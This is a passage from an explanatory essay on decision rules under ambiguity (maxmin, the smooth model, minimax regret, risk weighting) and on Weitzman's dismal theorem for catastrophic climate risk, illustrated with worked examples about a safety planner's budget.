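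Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, review the experiments that followed, in which students, business owners, actuaries and executives all tended to avoid ambiguity, though not in every kind of bet. Ellsberg expected many people to prefer ambiguity when they had only a small chance of winning, since the true chance might be higher, and later experiments found that they did. With losses, people disliked ambiguity most when the loss was unlikely. W. Kip Viscusi and Harrell Chesson found that people began to prefer ambiguity once the probability of a loss reached about one half. Catastrophes are mostly unlikely losses, so we should expect people to be especially averse to ambiguity about them.

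Some ambiguity aversion seems to come from the way experimenters ask the question. When people price each bet separately instead of comparing a bet with clear odds to one with vague odds, the aversion shrinks substantially but does not vanish. A funder might therefore penalize a vague proposal more when reviewing it alongside a precise one.

### Maxmin

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known rule for ambiguity-averse choice in 1989. Their chooser has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, so she considers a set of them, C. She values each option f by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution P in the set:

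V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

She then picks the option with the highest value, which is why economists call the rule maxmin. The rule explains the usual choices from Ellsberg's three-colour urn. If the urn could contain any number of black balls from 0 to 60, the worst case for B is no black balls and the worst case for C is 60, so B has no chance of winning and C has a one-third chance. She therefore prefers A to B and D to C.

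Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule by weakening the independence axiom. They kept it only for mixtures with a constant option, one that pays the same in every state. They also added an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two options never thinks a coin flip between them is worse than either. This is attractive because a bet on black or a bet on yellow might have no chance of winning, but a person who flips a coin to choose between them has a one in three chance whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn.

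If the planner treats each of her three worlds as a possible distribution, maxmin makes her act as if the risk were 40%. The programme that removes a tenth of the risk in every world is then worth $40 billion to her, compared with $4.66 billion under the mean. Her 60/30/10 credences don't affect this value, so she would still pay $40 billion if her credence in the worst world fell from 10% to one in a million. If she added a world with a risk of 90%, she would pay $90 billion.

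However, the set need not include every world she can imagine. She might be sure that her credence in the 40% world should be between 5% and 15%, with her credence in the 0.1% world changing to compensate. Her mean risk would then lie between 2.67% and 6.66%, and maxmin would use 6.66%. A worst-case rule can therefore be mildly or extremely cautious, depending on which distributions go into the set, and the rule doesn't specify which to include.

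Ellsberg suggested a compromise in which the chooser averages an option's expected utility under her best estimate with its expected utility in the worst case, giving the best estimate more weight the more confident she is in it. If the planner gave 75% weight to her mean and 25% to the worst world, she would value the programme using a catastrophe risk of 0.75 × 4.66% + 0.25 × 40%, or 13.5%.

### The smooth model

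Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that keeps the credences. The chooser works out an option's expected utility in each world, applies a function φ to the result, and averages over the worlds:

V(f) = Σ P(w) φ(E_w[u(f)]).

If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, so it flattens out as utility rises, a loss of expected utility in a bad world matters more to her than an equal gain in a good one. The model separates how much ambiguity a person sees, represented by her credences over the worlds, from how much she dislikes it, represented by φ.

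A common choice is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion. Suppose a catastrophe would cost L and the planner's utility is proportional to money. Her expected utility in a world with risk p is −Lp. A small improvement there counts in proportion to the slope of φ at that point, which is proportional to exp(aLp). She therefore acts as if she had multiplied her credence in each world by exp(aLp) and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. With aL = 3, the weights are:

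| Risk | Credence | exp(3p) | Credence × exp(3p) | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 1.003 | 0.602 | 48.1% |
| 2% | 30% | 1.062 | 0.319 | 25.4% |
| 40% | 10% | 3.320 | 0.332 | 26.5% |
| Sum | 100% | | 1.252 | 100% |

Averaging the three risks with the new weights gives 11.2%, compared with a mean of 4.66%. The 11.2% is the effective risk for a small measure that cuts every risk in the same proportion. This effective risk rises with a, from 6.3% when aL = 1 to 34.1% when aL = 10, and approaches the maxmin figure of 40% as aL grows without limit.

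The planner cannot learn which value of a to use from evidence about the catastrophe, because a describes her attitude. She could find it by asking herself what known risk would be as bad as the uncertain one she faces. If aL = 3, that known risk is ln(1.252)/3, or 7.5%. So if she would accept a known risk of 7.5% in place of the uncertain one, but not a known risk of 8%, her aL is about 3.

The 7.5% is also the risk above which a world gains weight and below which it loses weight. Every multiplier in the table is above one, but the weights have to add up to 100%, so a world gains weight only if its multiplier is above the average of 1.252, which corresponds to a risk of 7.5%. A measure that works only in the 2% world therefore loses value, because that world's weight falls from 30% to 25.4%.

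### Minimax regret

Savage proposed a different rule in 1951, known as minimax regret. The regret of an option in a given world is the difference between its value there and the value of the best option for that world. The chooser picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

choose f to minimize max over w of [max over g of V_w(g) − V_w(f)],

where V_w(f) is the expected value of option f in world w, and g ranges over all the available options.

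Suppose the programme that removes a tenth of the risk costs $1 billion. If the planner buys it, her largest regret is $0.9 billion, in the 0.1% world, where the programme is worth only $0.1 billion. If she doesn't, her largest regret is $39 billion, in the 40% world, so under minimax regret she should buy. For a single yes-or-no decision like this, the most she should pay under the rule is halfway between the programme's smallest and largest benefits, which here is $20.05 billion. Like maxmin over the three worlds, minimax regret doesn't use her credences, but it does count money wasted in safe worlds.

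The main defect of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the same programme costs $25 billion. The largest regret is $24.9 billion from buying it and $15 billion from doing nothing, so the planner does nothing. Then she is offered an emergency plan for $95 billion that would halve the risk in the 40% world and leave it unchanged in the others, and she can buy only one of the two. The plan's net benefit in the 40% world is $105 billion, more than any other option's, so regret in that world is now measured against it. The largest regret becomes $105 billion for doing nothing, $95 billion for the emergency plan and $90 billion for the programme. She now buys the programme she turned down before, although its cost and benefits are the same.

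### Ambiguity aversion can lower spending

The table shows the most the planner would pay, in billions of dollars, for each of six measures under each rule. The smooth model uses aL = 3, maxmin treats each world as a possible distribution, and minimax regret assumes a yes-or-no decision.

| Measure | Expected value | Smooth model | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tenth of the risk in every world | 4.66 | 10.7 | 40 | 20.05 |
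| Halve the risk in every world | 23.3 | 45.6 | 200 | 100.25 |
| Halve the risk in the 40% world only | 20 | 42.5 | 200 | 100 |
| Remove all risk in the 0.1% and 2% worlds | 6.6 | 5.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Remove a tenth of the risk in the 2% world only | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower the risk by 0.05 points in every world | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The smooth model gives $10.7 billion for the first measure instead of 11.2% of $100 billion because the planner becomes less worried about the worst world as the measure takes effect.)

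An ambiguity-averse planner wants to spend more on measures that work in the worst worlds and less on measures that work in the others, rather than more on safety in general. If a measure lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points in every world, reweighting the worlds does not change its value.

She may even turn down a free measure that lowers her mean risk. Suppose a safety system would remove all the risk in the two safer worlds but raise the risk in the worst world from 40% to 41%. It would lower her mean risk by 0.56 percentage points, which is worth $5.6 billion in expected value and $2.7 billion in the smooth model. Under maxmin, she would need a payment of $10 billion to accept it.

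### Insurance, prevention and the value of a life

Economists found the same pattern in individuals' choices. They distinguish self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, from self-protection, which reduces its probability. A sprinkler system is mostly self-insurance against fire, while safer wiring is self-protection.

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, studied both with the smooth model. When the only possibilities are a loss and no loss, ambiguity aversion always makes people buy more insurance and more self-insurance, because these do the most good in the worst world. In the planner's example, a stockpile that reduced the cost of the catastrophe from $1 trillion to $900 billion would be worth $100 billion times the risk in each world, the same as a measure that removed a tenth of the risk everywhere.

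Alary and colleagues considered self-protection that lowers the probability of a loss by the same amount in every scenario. They found that ambiguity aversion usually makes people willing to pay less for it. An ambiguity-averse person acts as if the loss were more likely than its mean probability. This doesn't change the benefit of an equal cut, but it makes the payment more of a burden, because she gives more weight to the case where the loss happens anyway and she is poorer and misses the money more.

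Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, had found the opposite, that ambiguity aversion increases self-protection. As Alary and colleagues explain, Snow assumed that effort cuts the probability of a loss by the same proportion in every scenario, so it reduces the probability most where a loss is most likely. The two results are consistent, and the planner's table contains both kinds of measure. The result of Alary and colleagues is stronger for an action that spreads the possible probabilities further apart.

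The timing of the payment also matters. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger 2014) models people who pay for prevention in one period and face the loss in the next, as when a young person exercises to avoid a heart attack in old age. The payment then lowers their well-being by the same amount whether or not the loss happens later. If prevention cuts the risk equally in every scenario, ambiguity aversion leaves willingness to pay unchanged when φ is exponential, as the planner's is, and raises it when a person's aversion to ambiguity weakens as her prospects improve. Most large safety programmes are paid for long before anyone knows whether they were needed, so Berger's model probably fits them better than a single-period model.

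The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of dying. Someone who would pay $1,000 to lower that risk by one in 10,000 values a statistical life at $10 million. Treich (2010), in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, showed that ambiguity aversion raises this value if extra wealth is worth more to a person alive than dead. An ambiguity-averse person acts as if death were more likely, so she gives up less by spending money on safety, since she may not live to use it.

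However, Treich's numerical example suggested that this effect is too small to justify the large extra margin that environmental regulators seem to allow for ambiguous risks. He also found that ambiguity aversion reduces the utility a person loses by making an effort to protect herself, but may well reduce the utility she gains from it too, so the overall effect is unclear. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2018), in *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity*, found that ambiguity aversion alone doesn't guarantee that a person will value her life more highly when she perceives more ambiguity than before. A regulator therefore can't justify adding a margin to every ambiguous risk just by pointing out that the public dislikes ambiguity.

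### Raiffa's coin

These models describe how many people choose, but a planner spending other people's money also needs to know whether choosing that way is reasonable. Howard Raiffa gave the standard argument against such choices in 1961. Suppose someone who prefers A to B and D to C in Ellsberg's three-colour urn must choose between two packages. In the first, a fair coin decides whether she gets A or D. In the second, it decides whether she gets B or C. She prefers each bet in the first package to its counterpart in the second, so she should prefer the first package.

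But the packages are identical, so, as Raiffa put it, "Something must give!" Each is a 50% chance of $100, whatever the colour of the ball. In the first package, A wins and D loses if the ball is red, and D wins and A loses if it is black or yellow. In the second, exactly one of B and C wins for each colour.

A defender of ambiguity aversion can reply that the coin removes the ambiguity. B and C are unattractive because their chances of winning depend on the number of black balls, but they depend on it in opposite directions, so a coin flip between the two bets cancels the effect. On this view, a person can dislike each bet and still not mind a coin flip between them. Raiffa's argument assumes the independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler gave up.

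K. R. W. Brewer objected on more practical grounds in 1963 that Raiffa's argument works only for someone who is free to bet on either an event or its opposite. A player who can bet on either colour in the unknown urn can pick one by tossing a coin, which gives her a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. The planner loses if the catastrophe happens, and she cannot toss a coin to decide whether the 40% world is the dangerous one. So she cannot escape her ambiguity in the way Raiffa recommends, although she may have other reasons to ignore it.

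Experiments give Raiffa some support. Yoram Halevy offered people Ellsberg's bets along with two-stage lotteries whose chances were all known. Machina and Siniscalchi report that those who correctly treated a two-stage lottery like the equivalent simple one were typically neutral towards ambiguity. Some people's ambiguity aversion may therefore be part of a general difficulty with multi-stage lotteries, which they might want to correct if someone explained it.

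### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because he asked for a single decision. When information arrives between decisions, the same preferences lead to behaviour that most economists would call absurd. They worked through several cases in an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008).

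Their urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A player wins $10 if a ball drawn at random is yellow, and can choose either black or red as a second winning colour. A player who follows maxmin chooses red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds, worth $6.67. Black and yellow together might have a chance of only one third, worth $3.33.

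Now suppose that before she chooses, somebody will tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, 40 black balls and between 0 and 80 red ones remain possible. The chance of red could now be zero, while the chance of black is at least one third, so she will switch to black. She can foresee that this will leave her with black and yellow, the combination she thinks is worse, so she would pay up to $3.33 not to be told.

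If she doesn't foresee the switch, she can do even worse. She might pay a small fee for the right to choose red, then change her mind after the news and choose black, which she could have had for free.

A player who forces herself to keep to her plan avoids this problem but commits the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose she first has to decide whether to buy the $10 prize on yellow, and plans to choose red if she buys it and black if she doesn't. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, the prize is worthless and any money she spent on it is gone, but her choice between red and black still depends on whether she bought it.

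Marciano Siniscalchi answers that the player should predict what she will do after each piece of news and pick the best plan that she will actually carry out. In his 2009 reply, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, he argued that refusing information reflects a trade-off. Information has value even under ambiguity, but keeping to a plan is sometimes more valuable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people have good reasons to bind themselves against an opponent or an addiction, but they object that the player's only obstacle here is her own way of thinking about uncertainty, which she is free to change.

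Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that she instead change how she updates. After learning that the ball is not yellow, she would drop any distributions that would make her change her plan, here those with fewer than 20 red balls. This keeps her consistent, but it has a serious drawback, because her beliefs about the urn then depend on her earlier plan as well as the evidence.

The planner's perfect test, which identifies her world before she decides, does not create this conflict because it leaves no ambiguity. But maxmin still undervalues the test. For the measure that halves the risk in every world and costs $20 billion, the test is worth $14.7 billion under expected value, $13.5 billion in the smooth model and nothing under maxmin. A planner who minimizes her largest regret would pay up to $19.5 billion for it. Under maxmin, she would buy the measure without the test, and she would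 still buy it if the test identified the 40% world, so her worst case is the same. The test could help her only by preventing her from wasting $20 billion in a safer world, and that saving has no weight under maxmin.

This seems a more serious problem for a safety budget than the urn examples, because under the most cautious of these rules the planner has no reason to pay for research into which world she is in.

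### Choosing without a basis for the weights

Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler answered the charge of irrationality in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They argued that a rational choice has to be justified as well as consistent. A person with no information about an event can make her choices consistent by picking a probability, but she cannot justify acting on an arbitrary one. It may then be more rational to admit that she has no probability and accept some inconsistency.

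In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede part of this. They say that the Bayesian method does not answer what makes beliefs reasonable, but they dispute that ambiguity aversion answers it any better. Maxmin replaces an arbitrary probability with a set of probabilities, and, as shown earlier, much depends on whether that set stops at 6.66% or at 40%.

The defence also suits maxmin and minimax regret better than the smooth model, because it can excuse a planner who has no basis for weighting the worlds. The smooth model uses the 60/30/10 credences in full and then penalizes the spread between worlds. A planner who accepts those credences can't justify the penalty by saying she has none, so she has to treat her dislike of ambiguity as a preference in its own right. People may be entitled to such a preference about their own lives, but it is harder to see why it should decide how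 many other people are protected.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices more simply, as a habit carried over from ordinary life. A stranger who offers a bet on an urn of unknown contents may have filled it to make the other person lose, so people sensibly avoid such bets, and they still avoid them in laboratories where nobody has rigged the urn. On this explanation, worst-case thinking suits risks posed by an adversary. An attacker looks for the weakest point in a defence, so a planner guarding against sabotage should expect something close to the worst case, but she has no such reason to expect it from an asteroid.

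### Aversion to bad outcomes

Ambiguity aversion is easy to confuse with aversion to bad outcomes and aversion to making no difference, though the three can lead to opposite spending decisions. An essay by the research group Rethink Priorities on how to choose between charitable causes distinguishes them.

Lara Buchak's theory, which the argument for the mean mentioned briefly, is about bad outcomes. List an option's possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. The option's risk-weighted expected utility is

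u₁ + Σ r(probability of getting at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁),

with the sum running from i = 2 to n. The chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so she is cautious.

The planner faces only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Under Buchak's rule with r(x) = x², a mean risk of 4.66% counts as 1 − 0.9534², or 9.1%. It would count as the same 9.1% if she knew that the risk was 4.66%, so the increase is not due to ambiguity aversion, though it looks similar. Buchak's rule also nearly doubles the value of every small reduction in the mean, whichever world it comes from, while the smooth model raises the value of some measures and lowers that of others.

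In the planner's problem, the catastrophe is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers what follows if a worse one is possible. He compares four possible futures, measuring the value of each in equivalent years of very happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
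| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can use her money to lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, which raises the probability of each other future in proportion. She can instead give it to a charity that raises the probability of extinction by the same amount. Lowering the probability of extinction has a much higher expected value, about a billion happy years more than doing nothing, because a long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one.

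Moderate caution reverses the ranking. With r(x) = x¹·⁵, the chance of a long happy future counts as about one in 32 million, and the chance of a long miserable one as about one in 6.7 million. Any reduction in extinction risk then does more harm than good, so the cautious donor should prefer to hasten extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this as a reason to reject the way the model values futures, or the view that only consequences matter, and he takes no side.

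Rethink Priorities concluded that aversion to bad outcomes makes people more inclined to reduce existential risk. Its disagreement with Pettigrew is about which outcome is worst. Caution favours preventing extinction if nothing worse is possible, but it can favour extinction if survival has even a very small chance of leading to something far worse. In that case, the result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

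### Aversion to making no difference

A donor may also care whether her own money achieves anything. Halving the risk in the 40% world has a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe, because that world has a 10% probability of being real and the measure would turn a disaster into a safe outcome 20% of the time there. A donor who is cautious about outcomes likes this measure because it makes the world safer, but one who is cautious about her own effect sees a 98% chance of wasting her money.

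The table applies r(x) = x² first to how the world turns out and then to the difference the donor makes.

| Measure | Expected value | Cautious about outcomes | Cautious about making a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tenth of the risk in every world | $4.66 billion | $8.9 billion | $22 million |
| Halve the risk in the 40% world only | $20 billion | $38.5 billion | $400 million |
| Remove a tenth of the risk in the 2% world only | $600 million | $1.1 billion | $360,000 |

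The same degree of caution that about doubles the budget in one column cuts it at least fiftyfold in the other. Most work on preventing catastrophes has only a small chance of averting one, so donors who are cautious in this way tend to prefer charities with visible and reliable results.

Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill examined this attitude in *On the Desire to Make a Difference*. They argue that a benevolent person wants the world to be better, and that this desire can conflict with wanting to be the one who makes it better. For example, suppose one agency could halve the risk in every world, lowering the mean by 2.33 points. If it is cautious about making a difference, as in the table, it will pay up to $543 million. If five such agencies each provide a fifth of the same reduction, each will pay up to $22 million, or about $109 million in total. The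 world would be equally safe in either case, but the five agencies would together pay four fifths less because they share the credit.

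## Climate policy: fat tails and the social cost of carbon

The planner knows that her catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and is unsure only of its probability. With climate change, the size of the loss is uncertain too. Economists argue about how to average over both uncertainties mainly when they estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A government that uses a figure of $50 can justify any measure that prevents emissions for less than $50 a tonne.

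### From best guesses to averages

Economists calculate the social cost of carbon with integrated assessment models, which turn emissions into warming, warming into lost income, and future losses into a present value. The best known is William Nordhaus's DICE. Early studies usually gave each input its best-guess value, then varied a few inputs. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) describes the common alternative, Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model hundreds or thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions. The average of the runs then replaces the single best-guess result.

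The two results can differ a lot even if every best guess is the mean of its distribution. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is an example. On its own, a doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2°C, but warming sets off feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes a darker surface, which absorbs more sunlight. If f is the combined strength of the feedbacks, the sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − f). This table uses invented credences and assumes that damage grows with the square of the warming.

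| Feedback strength f | Credence | Warming | Damage, relative to the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 2°C | 0.44 |
| 0.6 (best guess) | 50% | 3°C | 1 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 6°C | 4 |
| Average: 0.6 | | 3.5°C | 1.61 |

The average feedback equals the best guess, but the average damage is 61% higher than the damage at the best guess. Dividing by 1 − f to get warming raises the high values disproportionately, and squaring the warming to get damage does so again.

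Averaging over uncertain inputs matters less in a model where damage rises gently. When Nordhaus ran DICE with uncertain inputs in 2008, the best-guess policy came close to the one with the highest expected value. Published estimates are far more lopsided. In 2005, the economist Richard Tol combined 103 of them into one distribution, with a median of $14 per tonne of carbon, a mean of $93 and a 95th percentile of $350. (Burning a tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.) A government that used the median would have priced emissions at less than a sixth of the mean.

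### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the expected loss might not be finite. Giving equal credibility to 22 studies of climate sensitivity cited by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 2007, he put the chance of a sensitivity above 7°C at about 5%, and above 10°C at about 1%. The studies left out the methane and carbon dioxide that warming could release from thawing soils. One estimate of that effect adds 0.067 to the feedback factor f, raising 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded these to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, within roughly two centuries. He called the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

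The evidence has since become more reassuring. In 2021, the IPCC judged it very likely that climate sensitivity lies between 2°C and 5°C. But Weitzman's theorem does not depend on his figures for warming. It uses two periods, the present and a time about 200 years away. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, as a fraction of today's, and let y be the natural logarithm of C, which falls towards minus infinity as C approaches zero. The argument has five steps.

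1. Suppose y follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation s. Extreme falls in consumption are then so improbable that every average is finite.
2. Nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from n observations, which stand for the findings of past studies. Before seeing any data, they give each value of s a weight proportional to s⁻ᵏ. A larger k means less initial weight on large values of s.
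3. To predict y, they average the bell curves for all the values of s that remain possible. No finite amount of data rules out the very wide curves, so the result has a fat tail. Far from the centre, its density shrinks only as fast as |y|⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾.
4. Utility is C¹⁻ᶯ/(1 − η), where η measures aversion to risk. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion. With η = 2, utility is −1/C, which falls without limit as C approaches zero. Marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, is C⁻ᶯ, or exp(η|y|) when consumption has fallen.
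5. The contribution of each extreme outcome to the average is its marginal utility times its density, or exp(η|y|)/|y|ⁿ⁺ᵏ. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so expected marginal utility is infinite. If η is above 1, expected utility is also minus infinity.

A mean loss, unlike a mean probability, can be infinite. Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a probability of 1%, and each tenfold increase in the loss halves its probability. The chance of any loss is only 2%, but the contributions to the expected loss are $10 billion, $50 billion, $250 billion and so on, which add up to infinity.

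The theorem holds for any finite amount of data, but the amount matters a lot in practice. With η = 2, the contributions shrink at first and start to grow once |y| passes roughly (n + k)/2. If n + k is 5, the growth starts when consumption has fallen by about 92%, which is a conceivable disaster. If n + k is 50, it starts when someone who now spends $10,000 a year is down to about a ten-millionth of a dollar. Nobody could survive on that, so in that case the infinity has no practical meaning.

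Weitzman used the same distinction to explain why climate change worried him more than other catastrophes. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions, and countless genetic mutations have gone through natural selection, which suggests that genes from modified crops will not overrun wild species. But nobody has observed how a planet responds when greenhouse gases rise this much this fast. He roughly estimated that, over two centuries, warming of more than 20°C was thousands of times as likely as a large asteroid impact.

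### Putting a limit on the loss

The simplest way to get rid of the infinity is to assume that no outcome is infinitely bad. Nordhaus showed in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, that without this assumption, Weitzman's utility function justifies extreme spending on tiny risks. If an asteroid could drive consumption to zero and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the function implies paying even if the chance of impact were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, although no society behaves that way.

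Weitzman set a limit himself. He assumed that civilization ends if consumption falls below some floor, and tied the floor to a number λ, which works like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilization. A λ of 100 means that people would give up 1% of their consumption to remove a one in 10,000 chance of the end. He thought 100 was about right for one person's life, and that the figure for civilization was presumably much higher. With η = 2, the share of consumption w that people would give up to remove a chance q of the end is qλ/(1 + qλ). For a chance of 0.5%, it is:

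| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The answer is finite but depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman saw this as the real lesson of the theorem, and the problem remains even without the infinity. Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

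Pindyck tested how much the shape of the tail matters once there is a limit. He compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century, each with about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more. The exponential distribution has a thin tail and gives a 0.7% chance of 10°C or more, while the fat-tailed Pareto distribution gives 4.1%. He assumed that warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, which is far harsher than DICE, and that marginal utility stops rising at some level of warming. His formulas give these results for η = 2:

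| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

With a limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions, because it assigns more probability to moderately high warming. Pindyck concluded that economists were paying too much attention to whether tails are fat and too little to how bad the worst outcomes would be. If a catastrophe is reasonably likely and people can prevent it at an acceptable cost, they should do so whatever the shape of the tail.

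He also pointed out that climate change is not the only danger. If there were 12 possible catastrophes and people would pay 10% of national income to avoid each one on its own, avoiding them all would cost 120% of income, so people would have to pay less for each, including climate change.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, agreed that the utility function was the theorem's weakest point. He replaced it with one in which relative risk aversion approaches zero as consumption does, and a parameter, ν, controls how bad zero consumption is. In his example, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowered expected marginal utility by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further made little difference. He also cited Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that, if utility is bounded, events with small enough probabilities cannot change which of two policies is better.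 But how small the probabilities must be depends on the bound, and in the table for λ, a 0.5% chance was enough to justify enormous sacrifices.

Millner pointed out that even if each person's utility has a limit, society's total may not, because a tiny minority who are extremely averse to risk can dominate the sum. He also noted that a disaster that drives consumption to zero would kill people, while Weitzman's formula in effect averages over whoever is alive. Millner preferred to add up how far each person's utility exceeds a fixed level, which gives catastrophes less weight.

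### What would be worth an unlimited sum

In the theorem, a small, guaranteed addition to future consumption has infinite value today. Several critics pointed out that this does not mean people should give up all of today's consumption. Suppose there is a 99% chance that future consumption will equal today's and a 1% chance that it will be zero. With η = 2, the first tiny amount set aside for people who would otherwise have nothing is infinitely valuable, but each further amount is worth much less. If both periods count equally, people should set aside about 13% of today's consumption. If the chance of zero consumption is 0.1%, they should set aside about 6%.

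Millner thought this reply assumed too much. It requires a store of goods that is certain to survive the catastrophe, while cutting emissions only makes catastrophe less likely. He therefore let spending on abatement change the distribution of warming. Suppose the density of extreme warming T shrinks like T⁻ᵍ, and consumption shrinks like T⁻ᵞ. Expected utility is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

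A standard model of climate feedbacks implies g = 2, and DICE's damage function implies γ = 2, so the expected loss is finite only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage function, γ is about 6.7 and η must be below 1.15. Pindyck puts the usual range for η at 1.5 to 4. If abatement cannot increase g, the expected loss is infinite however much people spend, and the theorem also applies to choices between policies.

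The same condition shows that expected utility is finite in Pindyck's fat-tailed example, where g is 7/3, γ is 1 and η is 2, even though he says that infinite expected marginal utility implies sacrificing close to 100% of national income to limit warming. Utility in the example is −1/C, or −(1 + T), and mean warming is 3°C, so expected utility is −4, compared with −1 if there is no warming. People would therefore give up 75% of their consumption to prevent all warming, compared with 67% with the thin tail. Both figures are large because the assumed damage is so severe, and the fat tail adds only eight percentage points.

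### Whether the tail is fat enough

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, the published version of his draft, says the theorem holds only under limited conditions, one of which is a tail fat enough to outweigh the fall in utility. To see whether real economies meet this condition, he examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of these periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused most of the worst declines.

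Nordhaus then fitted a power law, in which the chance that output falls to a fraction c of its former level or below is proportional to cᵏ. A smaller k means a fatter tail. He estimated k at 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Taking k as 3, he calculated that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which he thought unrealistically high.

That threshold is correct for expected utility, but for expected marginal utility, the quantity in Weitzman's theorem, it is 3. With the k of 2.4 from the worst disasters, the thresholds are 3.4 for expected utility and 2.4 for expected marginal utility, both within the range that Pindyck gives for η. The record is also a poor guide to a global collapse, because each of these countries could still trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol looked for fat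 tails in the social cost of carbon itself. Two of the three models they tested did not support the theorem, but the third did at low discount rates, and they could not reject the theorem for published estimates as a whole.

Nordhaus also objected to Weitzman's figures for climate sensitivity, which came from averaging the 95th percentiles of the 22 studies. If one study estimates a quantity from 10 observations and another from 10,000, averaging their margins of error gives a margin more than fifteen times too wide, because the second study alone is almost as precise as the two combined. As with forecasts, averaging is appropriate for rival theories but not for independent measurements. Separately, Nordhaus used 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice to argue that the sensitivity cannot be much above 12°C.

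Millner described a physical reason why extreme warming may be impossible within any given time. A more sensitive climate takes longer to respond. In a simple model, warming after t years is S[1 − exp(−K√t/S)], where S is the sensitivity and K is a constant. If K√t is 6°C after some period, a sensitivity of 3°C produces 2.6°C of warming by then, a sensitivity of 20°C produces 5.2°C, and even an infinite sensitivity produces only 6°C.

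He did not think this physical argument was enough to dismiss the theorem. In most models, consumption stays above zero at every temperature, even one at which blood would boil. If consumption does reach zero at some temperature, and the planet has any chance of eventually reaching that temperature, expected utility is again minus infinity for any η of 1 or more. The physical argument therefore implies that near-term catastrophe is less likely, but the expected loss is finite only if there is a limit on how bad the outcome can be.

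### The official figures

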